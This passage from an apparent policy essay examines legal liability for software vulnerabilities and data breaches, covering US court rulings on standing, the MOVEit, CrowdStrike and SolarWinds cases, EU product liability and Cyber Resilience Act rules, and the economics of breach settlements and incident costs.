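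Courts still disagreed after *TransUnion* about which victims of data breaches could sue. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), an appeals court let a former employee sue after Clop, the criminal group that later attacked MOVEit, published her data on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where stolen data is often traded. The court relied on her distress, the money she had spent and a substantial risk of fraud. In 2023, the appeals court in New York compared the exposure of a Social Security number to the long-recognised wrong of making private facts public. A third court, in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), allowed claims by people whose driving licence numbers had appeared on the dark web but not by those whose numbers had only been stolen.

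The standing requirement protects both developers and breached companies, but whether a claimant meets it can depend on what a thief does after the breach. Two equally careless companies may face very different liability because thieves published the data stolen from only one of them. Claimants can sometimes avoid the federal standing rule by suing in a state court with a looser one.

Standing also only allows plaintiffs to sue, and their claims can still fail. After someone stole a Starbucks laptop containing employees' details, an appeals court found in 2010 that the risk of identity theft gave the employees standing. In a separate ruling, the court upheld the dismissal of their case, partly because negligence required an actual loss and they had not shown one.

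### Tracing a loss to one breach

A victim of actual fraud still has to connect it to a particular breach. In *Resnick v. AvMed* (2012), a fairly strong case, thieves stole a health insurer's laptops, which held unencrypted records, and two customers became victims of identity theft 10 and 14 months later. Both said they had always guarded their information carefully and had never suffered identity theft before. The appeals court let the case continue because the fraud used the same kind of information that was on the laptops.

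That inference gets weaker as breaches become more common. Suppose a fraudster uses a Social Security number that thieves have taken from five companies, and each company has a 20% chance of being the source. A civil claimant normally has to show that a particular company more likely than not caused the harm, so all five could escape liability even though the number came from one of them. In Shavell's terms, each company has a good chance of not paying for harm it causes. A court could instead make each company pay 20% of the loss, but US courts have rarely done this outside cases about drugs and toxic substances. Some laws avoid the problem with *statutory damages*, a fixed sum that people can claim without proving what they lost.

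The difficulty protects both kinds of company, but a developer can also argue that a criminal carried out the attack, and that the customer may have set the program up badly or installed a patch late. The first argument doesn't always succeed, because courts often accept that a defendant can be liable for a crime it should have foreseen. The customer's share of the blame is harder to decide, and the largest lawsuit over a software outage depends partly on it.

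### MOVEit

The claims against Progress have passed some of these barriers. Judge Allison Burroughs, who oversees the MOVEit cases in Massachusetts, largely rejected the defendants' challenge to standing in December 2024. In July 2025, she let negligence claims go ahead against both Progress and four test groups of companies that used MOVEit (Grande, 2025, *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame*). Neither the licence nor the fact that Progress was only the developer stopped these claims at the outset.

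These rulings decided whether the claims could continue, and the judge has since cut back many of the claims. To win, the claimants would have to prove that Progress was careless and that this caused their losses. Several users of MOVEit have chosen to settle, including a family-owned Nebraska bank in March 2026, according to Law360.

### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Falcon security software that crashed Windows computers around the world. This was a safety failure rather than a security breach, but customers faced the same legal barriers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta put its loss at $500 million, and a lawyer for CrowdStrike replied that the company's liability should be under $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). If CrowdStrike is right, winning in court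 would get Delta less than 2% of its claimed loss.

The dispute over the contract explains much of that difference. Security Management, a trade magazine, quoted the security specialist Ilia Kolochenko as saying that most security companies' contracts exclude or cap such damages, which can leave a customer with "a nominal victory" that costs more than it brings in. Delta therefore sued for more than breach of contract, including gross negligence, fraud, a defective product and computer trespass (interfering with someone's computer without permission). A court might not apply the cap to some of those claims.

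In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled that Delta could try to prove CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error in its update by testing it on one computer. ch-aviation reported that the judge also allowed claims about unauthorised access, partly because Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had secretly changed how it delivered updates. She dismissed part of the fraud claim because of limits in the contract, and Delta withdrew two other claims. The two sides were still gathering evidence in March 2026.

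CrowdStrike filed its own lawsuit in October 2024, claiming that Delta's negligence caused the excessive cancellations and delays, and said that the airline had failed to modernise its old computer systems. This is the problem of shared precaution from the economic models. CrowdStrike could have tested the update, and Delta could perhaps have made its systems quicker to restart. If so, making CrowdStrike pay for all the losses would give airlines less reason to prepare for the next outage.

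Delayed passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike to limit their claims, but a federal court in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025. It ruled that a 1978 law that deregulated air travel overrides state-law claims related to airline services, according to CrowdStrike (2025). The passengers' appeal was pending in March 2026. In January 2026, a federal judge allowed some passengers to revive part of a separate case against Delta, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026).

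CrowdStrike's annual report lists about $178 million in expenses related to the outage over two financial years, after insurance, including lawyers and other professional services. Settlement offers to some customers were too small to be material, and insurance covered them entirely. CrowdStrike also gave customers extra products and credit to keep their business, which was a commercial cost rather than a legal one. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost large US companies $5.4 billion, about 30 times CrowdStrike's reported expenses.

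### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in Orion's updates, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which used the access to spy on federal agencies and companies.

The best-known cases against SolarWinds came from investors and their regulator. Shareholders said the company had misled them about its security, and it settled for $26 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the company and its head of security in 2023. A judge dismissed most of that case in July 2024 but kept a claim that a statement on the company's website had misdescribed its security. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 without obtaining a penalty.

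Securities law applies to what a company told investors, so a developer with poor security can avoid liability by describing that security honestly or vaguely. Damages depend on how far the share price fell, not on what customers lost. Shareholder suits can also fail. A court dismissed the one against CrowdStrike in January 2026, and the shareholders did not appeal.

### The EU's product liability rules

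The EU has chosen strict liability for defective software. Its product liability rules date from 1985, and lawmakers updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a device, as a download or as an online service. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover products placed on the market earlier.

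A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after release, which matters for AI systems whose behaviour changes with use.

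Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a home photo program and destroys a family's only copies of its pictures. The developer may be liable for the financial loss, even if it tested the program carefully. The attacker's involvement does not reduce what the developer owes, but the developer may owe less if the family was careless, for example by ignoring an update that would have fixed the flaw. This rule is much like the strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence that Beard and colleagues recommended for software that users maintain themselves.

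Security updates also change how long a developer remains responsible. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. A software developer can no longer use that defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as updates are within its control. A developer can therefore be liable for failing to publish updates, although the directive does not require it to publish them. It is not responsible for an owner's failure to install an update that it supplied.

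A developer can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It would probably not cover an ordinary programming error that a good review could have found. A developer cannot use its licence terms to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.

### Evidence and presumptions

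Strict liability would achieve little if claimants could not find out what went wrong in a complicated program. The new rules let a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. A developer can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

A court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court must then presume it. This last presumption could matter a great deal for AI models, since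 even their developers often cannot explain a particular output. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Industry critics have argued that these presumptions come close to reversing the burden of proof. The directive moves developers partway towards the position of the American banks in Anderson's cash machine comparison, but a claimant still has to produce some evidence first.

### Open-source software

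Developers who supply free and open-source software outside a commercial activity are exempt from the directive. This largely addresses Barnes's worry about volunteers who could not pay damages. If a company builds a volunteer's program into a product it sells, and a flaw in that program causes damage, the injured person can claim against the company but not the volunteer. The company therefore has a reason to check the free code it uses, or to pay someone to maintain it.

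A company that supplies a program free of charge may still be acting commercially if it takes personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only to improve the program's security, compatibility or interoperability with other software.

### Stolen data and destroyed data

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes. Leaking data does not count as destroying it, so if the attacker in the earlier example had only copied the family's photographs, the family would have no claim under the directive for the loss of privacy. The directive also does not cover purely financial loss by itself. Only individuals can claim, so an airline in Delta's position would have to rely on other law.

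The EU's new strict liability would therefore do little for the victims of a breach like MOVEit. They would rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets people claim compensation from organisations that decide how to use their data or process it for others. A developer that only supplies software for customers to run on their own computers usually does neither, so the GDPR makes the breached company liable. The developer pays only if that company can recover the money from it by contract or in court.

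Claimants can prove damage more easily under the GDPR than in the United States. After hackers stole tax data on more than 6 million people in Bulgaria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. It also required the organisation holding the data to prove that its security was appropriate. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data can itself count as damage, and suggested that about €100 might be suitable in a case involving Facebook users. At that rate, a breach affecting 10 million people could cost €1 billion if everyone claimed, though few people usually do.

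### Putting the directive into national law

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. National courts must still interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state. Delays can be long; France did not put the 1985 directive into its law until 1998, ten years after the deadline.

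The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, leaving the EU's product liability rules to cover defective AI systems.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is enforced by regulators rather than through lawsuits by injured people. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and fix flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

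A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Progress has revenue of about $1 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $25 million. That is nearly ten times the $2.6 million that the MOVEit breach cost it, after insurance, in the first half of its 2026 financial year. A regulator can impose a fine before anyone suffers harm, and no victim has to show standing or trace a loss to the manufacturer.

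The fine also has a ceiling that doesn't rise with the harm. In the worked example, a $25 million fine would close little of the gap between $35 million and $300 million. A regulator would also have to detect the violation, and the money goes to the state rather than the victims. Regulation works best for precautions that officials can specify and check, such as banning a shared default password. It is less suited to the search for unknown flaws, for which Lam recommended partial liability.

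The Cyber Resilience Act and the directive also reinforce each other. A product that breaks a mandatory security requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred may be presumed defective. A developer that skimps on required precautions could then face both a fine and an easier claim from anyone whose property or data an attacker destroyed.

### The American plan to shift liability

In March 2023, President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for legislation to make developers liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions. The legislation would have stopped developers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. It would also have created a *safe harbour* to protect developers that met a stated standard. The White House's reasoning was close to the least-cost-avoider argument. It wanted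 to place responsibility on the companies best able to prevent harm, rather than on users or on volunteers whose free code ends up in commercial products.

Choosing the standard was difficult. The strategy pointed to the Secure Software Development Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The framework is a set of practices such as reviewing code, controlling who can change it, and responding to reports of flaws. A developer can follow these practices and still release a dangerous program. Many of the practices also leave room for judgement, so a court might have to decide whether a developer had complied.

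James Dempsey, a specialist in technology law, proposed in 2024 that a developer be liable if its product contained any of a list of well-understood and avoidable flaws, such as a password written into the code. For subtler flaws, the developer could escape liability by showing that it had followed good development practices. Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky suggested a similar scheme, which would protect developers that follow the best practices and hold those that follow the worst automatically liable. Courts would apply ordinary negligence rules to developers in between.

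A safe harbour gives developers a strong reason to meet the standard but no legal reason to exceed it. Suppose a standard required the $5 million precaution that cuts the risk of a breach from 10% to 4%. A developer facing liability for the full $300 million would save $30 million a year in expected damages by complying. It would then owe nothing for any breach that still occurred, so it might ignore a new tool that could halve the remaining 4% risk for $1 million. Regular updates to the standard would reduce this problem, but someone would have to revise it as attackers changed their methods. Dempsey's design uses lists of specific flaws, which would be easier to apply than a general duty of care but would also need frequent revision.

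The Biden administration consulted legal scholars on shifting liability to developers but never published a draft bill, and Congress did not pass one. In January 2025, just before leaving office, Biden instead issued an executive order that would have required companies selling software to federal agencies to provide evidence of secure development, which officials could check. President Trump removed those requirements in June 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office also withdrew an older rule requiring agencies to collect signed statements from developers that they followed secure practices, though agencies may still ask for them. Trump's cyber strategy, published in March 2026, favoured lighter regulation and did not revive the plan to shift liability.

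The federal government can still penalise a developer that misleads it. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security flaws and misrepresented the security of their software. The case rested on what Illumina had told the government, so the Justice Department did not need to show that anyone had broken into the machines. The department will have fewer such cases to bring when developers no longer have to make statements about their security.

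## What class-action settlements pay

Breach lawsuits that get past the rules on standing, duty and proof usually settle. As of February 2024, no data breach class action had reached a verdict, according to Edgeworth Economics' *Value of Personal Information and Data Breach Class Action Settlements* (2024). Both sides have reasons to avoid a trial. The claimants risk a judge refusing to let them sue as a class, which would leave each with a claim too small to pursue. For the company, even a small chance of losing is a serious risk when millions of people could each collect damages. A claimants' lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *How and why data breach lawsuits are settled* said executives also don't want the bad press of a public trial about their security.

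### How a settlement is built

In late 2014 and early 2015, attackers accessed the records of about 79 million people at Anthem, a US health insurer. The records included Social Security numbers and health information. In 2017, Anthem agreed to pay $115 million into a settlement fund, then the largest for a data breach in the United States. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Adopting in Part Special Master's Report and Recommendation* (2018) describes in unusual detail where the money went.

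The claimants' lawyers, who had worked on contingency, asked for 33% of the fund in fees, or about $38 million. The judge was concerned that 329 people at 53 law firms had billed time to the case, and she awarded 27%, or about $31 million.

Administration cost another $23 million. More than $14 million of that was postage, because the administrator mailed notices to over 54 million people.

Credit monitoring, which warns people when someone applies for credit in their name, cost $26.2 million for four years. About 1.26 million people had signed up, so the fund paid about $21 per person. A customer buying a similar service individually would have paid about $480. The lawyers wanted the judge to value the service at its retail price, which would have added about $600 million to the settlement's apparent value. She refused, partly because people generally value a service at less than the same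 amount in cash.

About $35 million remained for the lawyers' expenses, documented losses and cash payments. People with receipts could claim up to $10,000 for costs the breach caused. Others could ask for cash instead of credit monitoring, and the court expected them to get $50 each.

Anthem also promised to nearly triple its yearly spending on data security for three years. This money was separate from the $115 million.

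Anthem's payment was fixed in advance, but in many settlements the company pays only what people claim. Nebraska Medicine, a hospital network, agreed to pay each person up to $300 for ordinary losses, up to $3,000 for extraordinary ones, and $20 an hour for up to six hours of lost time, with no set total. The restaurant chain California Pizza Kitchen made a similar agreement after a breach that affected more than 100,000 current and former employees. *Ninth Circuit Shoots Down Fee Award in Data Breach Class Action* (Inside Class Actions, 2025) reported that only 1.8% of them filed claims. The lawyers' $800,000 fee was about 45% of the settlement's value, and an appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider it.

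When a settlement creates a fixed fund, a low claims rate means larger cheques for the people who claim but does not change what the company pays. When the company pays per claim instead, it saves money each time someone ignores the notice.

### Equifax

Equifax is a credit bureau that collects financial histories on most American adults, including those who have never dealt with it. In 2017 intruders stole its data on about 147 million people by exploiting a flaw in Apache Struts, a free program for building websites. The volunteers who maintain Struts had released a patch about two months before the theft began, but Equifax had not installed it on the system the intruders entered. Equifax was much more clearly at fault than the developers of Struts.

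The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order Granting Final Approval of Settlement* (2020) describes an Equifax data breach settlement fund of $380.5 million, with up to $125 million more if documented losses exceeded it. Lawyers received $77.5 million in fees. People could claim up to $20,000 for documented losses, $25 an hour for up to 20 hours spent dealing with the breach, and up to ten years of credit monitoring. Equifax also agreed to spend at least $1 billion on data security and related technology over five years.

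In the Equifax settlement, people who already had credit monitoring could choose cash instead, which news reports described as $125. The settlement capped these payments at $31 million, enough to pay only 248,000 people in full. Far more applied. Within days the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, warned that claimants would get "nowhere near" $125, according to Morris (2019), in *Equifax Data Breach Victims Drained Its $31 Million Settlement Fund*. The eventual payments were $5 to $40 per person, according to the title of a post on the consumer finance blog Doctor of Credit, *(Update) The Famous Equifax Class Action Settlement Pays Out $5-$40 Per Person*.

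The final payments went out in late 2024. Equifax (2024) put the total for cash, documented losses and lost time at about $70 million. That is less than a fifth of the original fund and about 48 cents for each person whose data the intruders took.

### Why few people claim

Claims rates are low in most consumer class actions. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) examined 149 settlements, using records from seven companies that administer them. The median claims rate was 9%, and the average weighted by settlement size was 4%. Rates were about 10% where people received a packet with a claim form, 6% for postcards and 3% for email. The FTC could not tell whether the type of notice caused the difference, since a company that can mail a packet to its customers may also know them better.

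The FTC also showed sample notice emails to an online panel, and only 38% understood from the inbox that the message concerned a class action settlement or a refund. About 40% understood what they had to do to get paid. In settlements that required a claim, recipients cashed 77% of the cheques. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* (2019) concluded that settlements should pay people without a claim form wherever possible. A breached company often has the names and addresses to do this, but postage for 79 million cheques of less than a dollar each would use up much of the money.

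Claiming for an actual loss is harder. Only 6,809 people asked Anthem to reimburse their costs, about one in 11,600 of those affected, according to *Data Breach*, a guide by Morrison Foerster, a law firm that defends companies. Evidence is mixed on whether requiring documents reduces claims. The FTC found no clear relationship between documentation requirements and claims rates, but an earlier study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that rates fell by nearly 90% when claimants had to supply documentary proof, according to JD Supra's *FTC Seeks Information on Class Action*.

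This is why a promise of "up to $5,000" is a poor guide to what a settlement costs. AARP's *AT&T Customers Could Get $5K in $177M Settlement* (2026) reported that most people would get about $40 or less. The $5,000 is the most one person can receive for documented losses. If all 73 million people in AT&T's larger breach had claimed that much, the total would have been $365 billion, more than 2,000 times the money set aside for them. Comcast's $117.5 million settlement has a ceiling of $10,000, but the cash payment for people who don't claim losses was initially estimated at $50 (Bloomberg Law's *Comcast's $117.5 Million Data Breach Settlement Gets Court Nod* (2026)).

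### Dollars per person affected

Dividing the fund by the number of people affected gives a better measure of what the company paid per person. The table shows this figure for eight settlements, before fees and administrative costs.

| Settlement | Fund | People affected | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | $380.5m | 147m | $2.59 |
| T-Mobile | $350m | 77m | $4.55 |
| AT&T, first breach | $149m | 73m | $2.04 |
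| AT&T, second breach | $28m | 109m | $0.26 |
| Anthem | $115m | 79m | $1.45 |
| Conduent (proposed) | $80m | 62m | $1.29 |
| Home Depot (customers only) | $27.2m | 52m | $0.52 |
| Target (customers only) | $23.3m | 110m | $0.21 |
| California Pizza Kitchen | about $1.8m | over 100,000 | under $18 |

The figures for Anthem, Equifax, Home Depot and Target come from court orders. The number of people for T-Mobile comes from a less authoritative source, databreachcost.pages.dev's *Class-action breach settlements*. The AT&T figures come from ConsumerAffairs' *$177 million AT&T class action settlement may affect you*. The California Pizza Kitchen settlement had no fixed fund, so its entry is the value implied by the lawyers' fee.

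AT&T's $177 million settlement, which a judge approved on 2 October 2026, covers two breaches. The first exposed data that included Social Security numbers, and the second exposed records of calls and texts that AT&T kept on another company's cloud platform. Daily Voice's *AT&T's $177M Data Breach Settlement Approved* (2026) reported $59 million in legal fees and nearly 5 million claims, a claims rate of roughly 3% to 5%. People whose Social Security numbers leaked can expect about $40, almost 20 times the average per person affected, because so few others claimed. Some customers objected that T-Mobile had paid $350 million. T-Mobile's breach also exposed Social Security numbers, and its fund was more than twice as large per person as the one for AT&T's first breach.

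The low figures for Home Depot and Target leave out most of what those retailers paid. Thieves had taken card numbers, and banks bore much of the cost because they had to refund fraudulent purchases and issue new cards. Home Depot paid banks and card companies about $180 million through other settlements, so the fund for its customers was only about 13% of the total. The banks could show what they had spent, while cardholders had much less to claim because US law generally limits their liability to $50 when they report fraud.

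Settlements involving software developers are less common. Finastra, which makes software for banks, has agreed to pay $3.125 million after intruders took files from its file-transfer platform in October 2024. Most people in the class had never dealt with Finastra, because the files belonged to its clients, according to Levine (2026), in *Finastra Data Breach Settlement Payout*. Finastra ran the platform itself, so it was both a developer and the breached company, unlike Progress, whose customers ran MOVEit. Fees and costs may take up to $1.18 million of Finastra's fund, and a judge will consider the settlement on 14 December 2026.

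### Which breaches lead to lawsuits and settlements

The table contains only breaches that led to a settlement, and many breaches never lead to a lawsuit. In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Sasha Romanosky, David Hoffman and Alessandro Acquisti used statistical models and the court records of more than 230 federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2010 to estimate which breaches led to suits and which suits settled. The law professor Daniel Solove has summarised their results.

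A company's odds of being sued after a breach were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm and six times greater when the breach involved financial information. The odds were more than six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a company would otherwise have a 4% chance of being sued, odds 3.5 times greater would raise the chance to about 13%, and odds six times lower would reduce it to about 0.7%.

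About half of the cases settled. The odds of settlement were ten times greater after a cyberattack than after the loss or theft of equipment such as a laptop. Companies settled 30% more often when claimants alleged financial loss or a court had allowed them to sue as a class. Claimants won a ruling from a judge or jury in only two cases.

These results suggest that liability depended partly on harm, as it should under economic theory, but they are only correlations. Companies that offered free credit monitoring may have handled the breach better in other ways, or had better lawyers. Free monitoring may also reduce lawsuits without reducing much harm, in which case a company could escape most of its liability cheaply. The cases also predate the Supreme Court's recent rulings on standing and all the settlements in the table.

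The researchers also asked lawyers in 86 cases about payments and got information on 28. Settlements averaged about $2,500 per claimant, though most were around $500, and the money often went only to the few people named in the lawsuit. Lawyers' fees averaged $1.2 million. With so few replies, these averages could be far from typical.

### Lawsuits with a fixed price

Payments are much larger when a law sets statutory damages. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work and reserves the highest awards for wilful infringement. The settlement covered about 482,000 books, so it came to roughly $3,100 per book before legal fees.

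If Anthropic had lost, it would have owed about $360 million at $750 per book, or $72 billion at $150,000 per book. The authors did not have to show that they had lost sales. Anthropic paid about 2,000 times as much per book as Anthem paid per person, but the difference in harm was probably much smaller. An author might earn a few dollars from one sale, although a licence to train AI on the book could be worth much more.

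Illinois has a similar rule for fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, people can claim $1,000 when a company breaks the law negligently and $5,000 when it does so recklessly or intentionally, for example by collecting such data without proper consent. In 2019 the state's highest court held that people can sue without showing any further injury. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle claims that it had scanned faces in users' photographs. About 22% of the class filed claims, and each claimant received more than $340.

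In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had taken fingerprints from truck drivers without proper consent 45,600 times, and the court awarded $5,000 for each violation, or $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million, about $1,600 per violation. The drivers did not have to prove that anyone had stolen or misused their fingerprints.

Fixed damages can also become very large. In 2023 Illinois's highest court ruled that each fingerprint scan was a separate violation, so the restaurant chain White Castle, which had workers scan their fingers to use its computers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The state changed the law in August 2024 to allow only one recovery per person, as Milberg's *Class Action Settlements Break $40 Billion for Third Straight Year* explains. Lawyers still filed 427 new biometric privacy cases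 that year, slightly more than in 2023.

A similar rule for ordinary data breaches would have to set a low amount per person. Even $100 each would have cost Equifax $14.7 billion, more than four times its 2017 revenue. Damages that large would raise Shavell's judgment-proof problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, could not afford a large payment for biometric privacy claims, so in 2025 a court approved a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in the company.

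### What the payments say about harm

Whether $1.45 per person is too little depends on the average harm, which settlements don't measure. The parties bargain over what a court might award and how likely the claimants are to win. A $2 settlement is reasonable if claimants have a 10% chance of winning $20 each, or if they are certain to win $2. The same payment could therefore reflect a large harm that the law makes hard to prove or a small harm that is easy to prove.

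An expert for the claimants in the Anthem case estimated damages at $10 per person, based on the black-market price of stolen personal information. By that measure, the fund covered 14.5% of the harm. But criminals pay for data according to what they might earn from it, and victims can lose far more than criminals gain, as Anderson's spam example showed, though many people whose records are stolen lose nothing.

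The number of claims does not measure the harm either. Very few people claim reimbursement, which Morrison Foerster considers consistent with companies' argument that few people, if any, are harmed. But victims may also have failed to claim because they lost their receipts, got their money back from a bank, or never learned which breach led to the fraud. People who claim a flat payment may have suffered no loss.

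The amount of harm caused by even the largest breaches is open to dispute. Equifax said in 2024 that there was still no evidence that anyone had sold or used the data stolen from it. US prosecutors have charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, and a government collecting intelligence may not want to open fraudulent credit cards. In that case, $2.59 per person might exceed the average financial loss. But Equifax benefits from this conclusion, and when a thief uses a Social Security number, there is rarely evidence of where it came from.

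### Whether settlements deter

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, doubted that the Equifax settlement would do enough to make companies improve their security. EFF said the whole package, including payments to regulators, was worth at most about $700 million, less than Equifax's revenue for a single quarter. It blamed the law, which had been slow to recognise the harm from a breach and so gave the claimants' lawyers too little leverage. EFF wanted statutory damages and a strict duty of care for companies that hold data useful for identity theft.

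Comparing a settlement with the company's revenue is a poor way to judge whether it deters weak security. A $700 million loss would justify a lot of patching even at a company with much larger revenue, provided its managers thought a breach was reasonably likely. The share of the fund spent on lawyers and postage is a good objection to settlements as compensation, but it is also a poor measure of deterrence, because the company pays the full amount, except for any part its insurer covers, wherever the money goes.

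A security specialist told TechTarget that legislation was the quickest way to improve security, but calculated that Equifax would have been fined about $134 million under Europe's privacy law. That is roughly a third of what it paid into the settlement fund, although victims could also have sued under European law.

Lawyers who defend companies argue that settlements mostly reward litigation. The law firm Duane Morris predicts in *DMCAR Trend #7* that payouts will keep attracting new lawsuits as long as companies are willing to settle. Solove, who thinks courts should recognise the harm from breaches more often, also suspects that many companies settle mainly because it costs less than going to court. If so, a careful company may pay nearly as much as a careless one. Anthem paid $115 million even though state insurance regulators had found its security before the breach reasonable.

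But David Berger, a claimants' lawyer, told TechTarget that he had never handled a case in which he wondered how the attackers had got in, because the breached companies all had poor security. Lawyers prefer to sue companies that look careless, so his cases are not a random sample. Even if some careful companies do pay, the deterrent remains, since they would pay under strict liability too. The greater problem is that nobody knows whether the payments match the harm.

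Promised security spending could matter more than cash, since it may prevent the next breach. Equifax promised to spend $1 billion on security, more than two and a half times its settlement fund, and must let an independent assessor check its security. An expert for the claimants thought the required measures would probably have prevented the breach if they had already been in place.

It is unclear how much of this spending the lawsuits caused. The judge in the Anthem case refused to count the promised spending toward the value of the settlement, partly because Anthem might have spent much of the money anyway after such a damaging breach. Equifax says it has spent more than $1.5 billion on transforming its security and technology. If that figure covers the same kind of spending as the court's $1 billion minimum, Equifax spent well over the minimum, and the requirement may have changed little.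 A court order can still stop a company from cutting its security budget once public attention fades, but it binds only a company that has already had a breach.

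## What breaches cost the companies that suffer them

A settlement is only part of what a breach costs. Target's 2013 breach had cost it at least $291 million by May 2016, according to eWeek's *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches*. The settlement with its customers came to $23.3 million including fees and administration, about 8% of the total cost. Miller (2024), in *Navigating Data Security Challenges*, puts the part for compensating victims at no more than $10 million, about 3% of the total cost. Theriot and Gowan (2023), in *Does Decomposing Losses Improve Our Understanding of the Financial Impact*, divided the losses from 17,796 incidents into response costs, fines and judgments, and secondary costs. They modelled the probability of the last two separately because many breaches involve neither.

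Only 4% to 6% of publicly reported breaches lead to a class action, according to Miller. Liability can also be a small part of what a breach costs. CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the US government's cybersecurity agency, breaks down 2,003 insurance claims from smaller organisations. Only 97 of them recorded a legal settlement, at an average of $264,000. That puts settlements at about 7% of the total cost, or about 12% with legal defence and regulators' penalties included. Doubling these liability costs, with nothing else changed, would have raised the organisations' average bill by only about 12%. Crisis services, such as investigators and notification letters, accounted for about 42% of the total.

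### The RAND study

The best-known study of the total cost to companies is by Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who also worked on the study of breach lawsuits. It used about 12,000 incidents recorded by Advisen, a company that supplies data to insurers. The incidents included data breaches, attacks that disrupted services, phishing, and companies' own privacy violations. The costs covered investigation, notification, customer support, credit monitoring and legal action.

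RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reported that a typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. RAND researcher Sasha Romanosky compared this with the 5% of revenue that businesses are thought to lose to fraud, and concluded that they "lack a strong incentive" to spend more on security.

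These figures come from the 921 incidents, out of 12,000, that had cost data. CISA gives the median loss (the middle value when losses are ranked) as $250,000 for those 921 and $170,000 for the 602 data breaches among them. The figures may be too high because large breaches are more likely to become public, or too low because the records usually omit lost revenue and damage to reputation.

Companies lose money to fraud every year, but pay for a breach only when they have one. With a 10% chance of a breach each year, a cost of 0.4% of revenue averages 0.04% a year, so the gap between fraud losses and breach costs is even wider than Romanosky's figures suggest. But a company can't use its fraud losses to decide how much to spend on security, because that depends on how much loss another dollar of security would prevent. Breach costs may also be low because companies' existing precautions work.

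### Why averages and typical costs differ

Suppose 100 companies have breaches. Ninety-nine of them lose $200,000 each, and one loses $500 million. The median loss is $200,000, but the mean is about $5.2 million, 26 times as much. Without the one large breach, the mean would also be $200,000.

Romanosky's data look much like this. The mean cost of a data breach was $5.9 million, and the most expensive cost $572 million, about 16% of the total for all 602 breaches. In an interview for NetDiligence's *Data Breach Costs* (2015), Romanosky called the average "a very misleading figure" and preferred the median as a guide to what most companies face. NetDiligence, which collects insurance claims data, agreed that the typical cost was easy to absorb, but pointed out that one organisation in a group with a median loss of $154,000 had lost almost $5 million.

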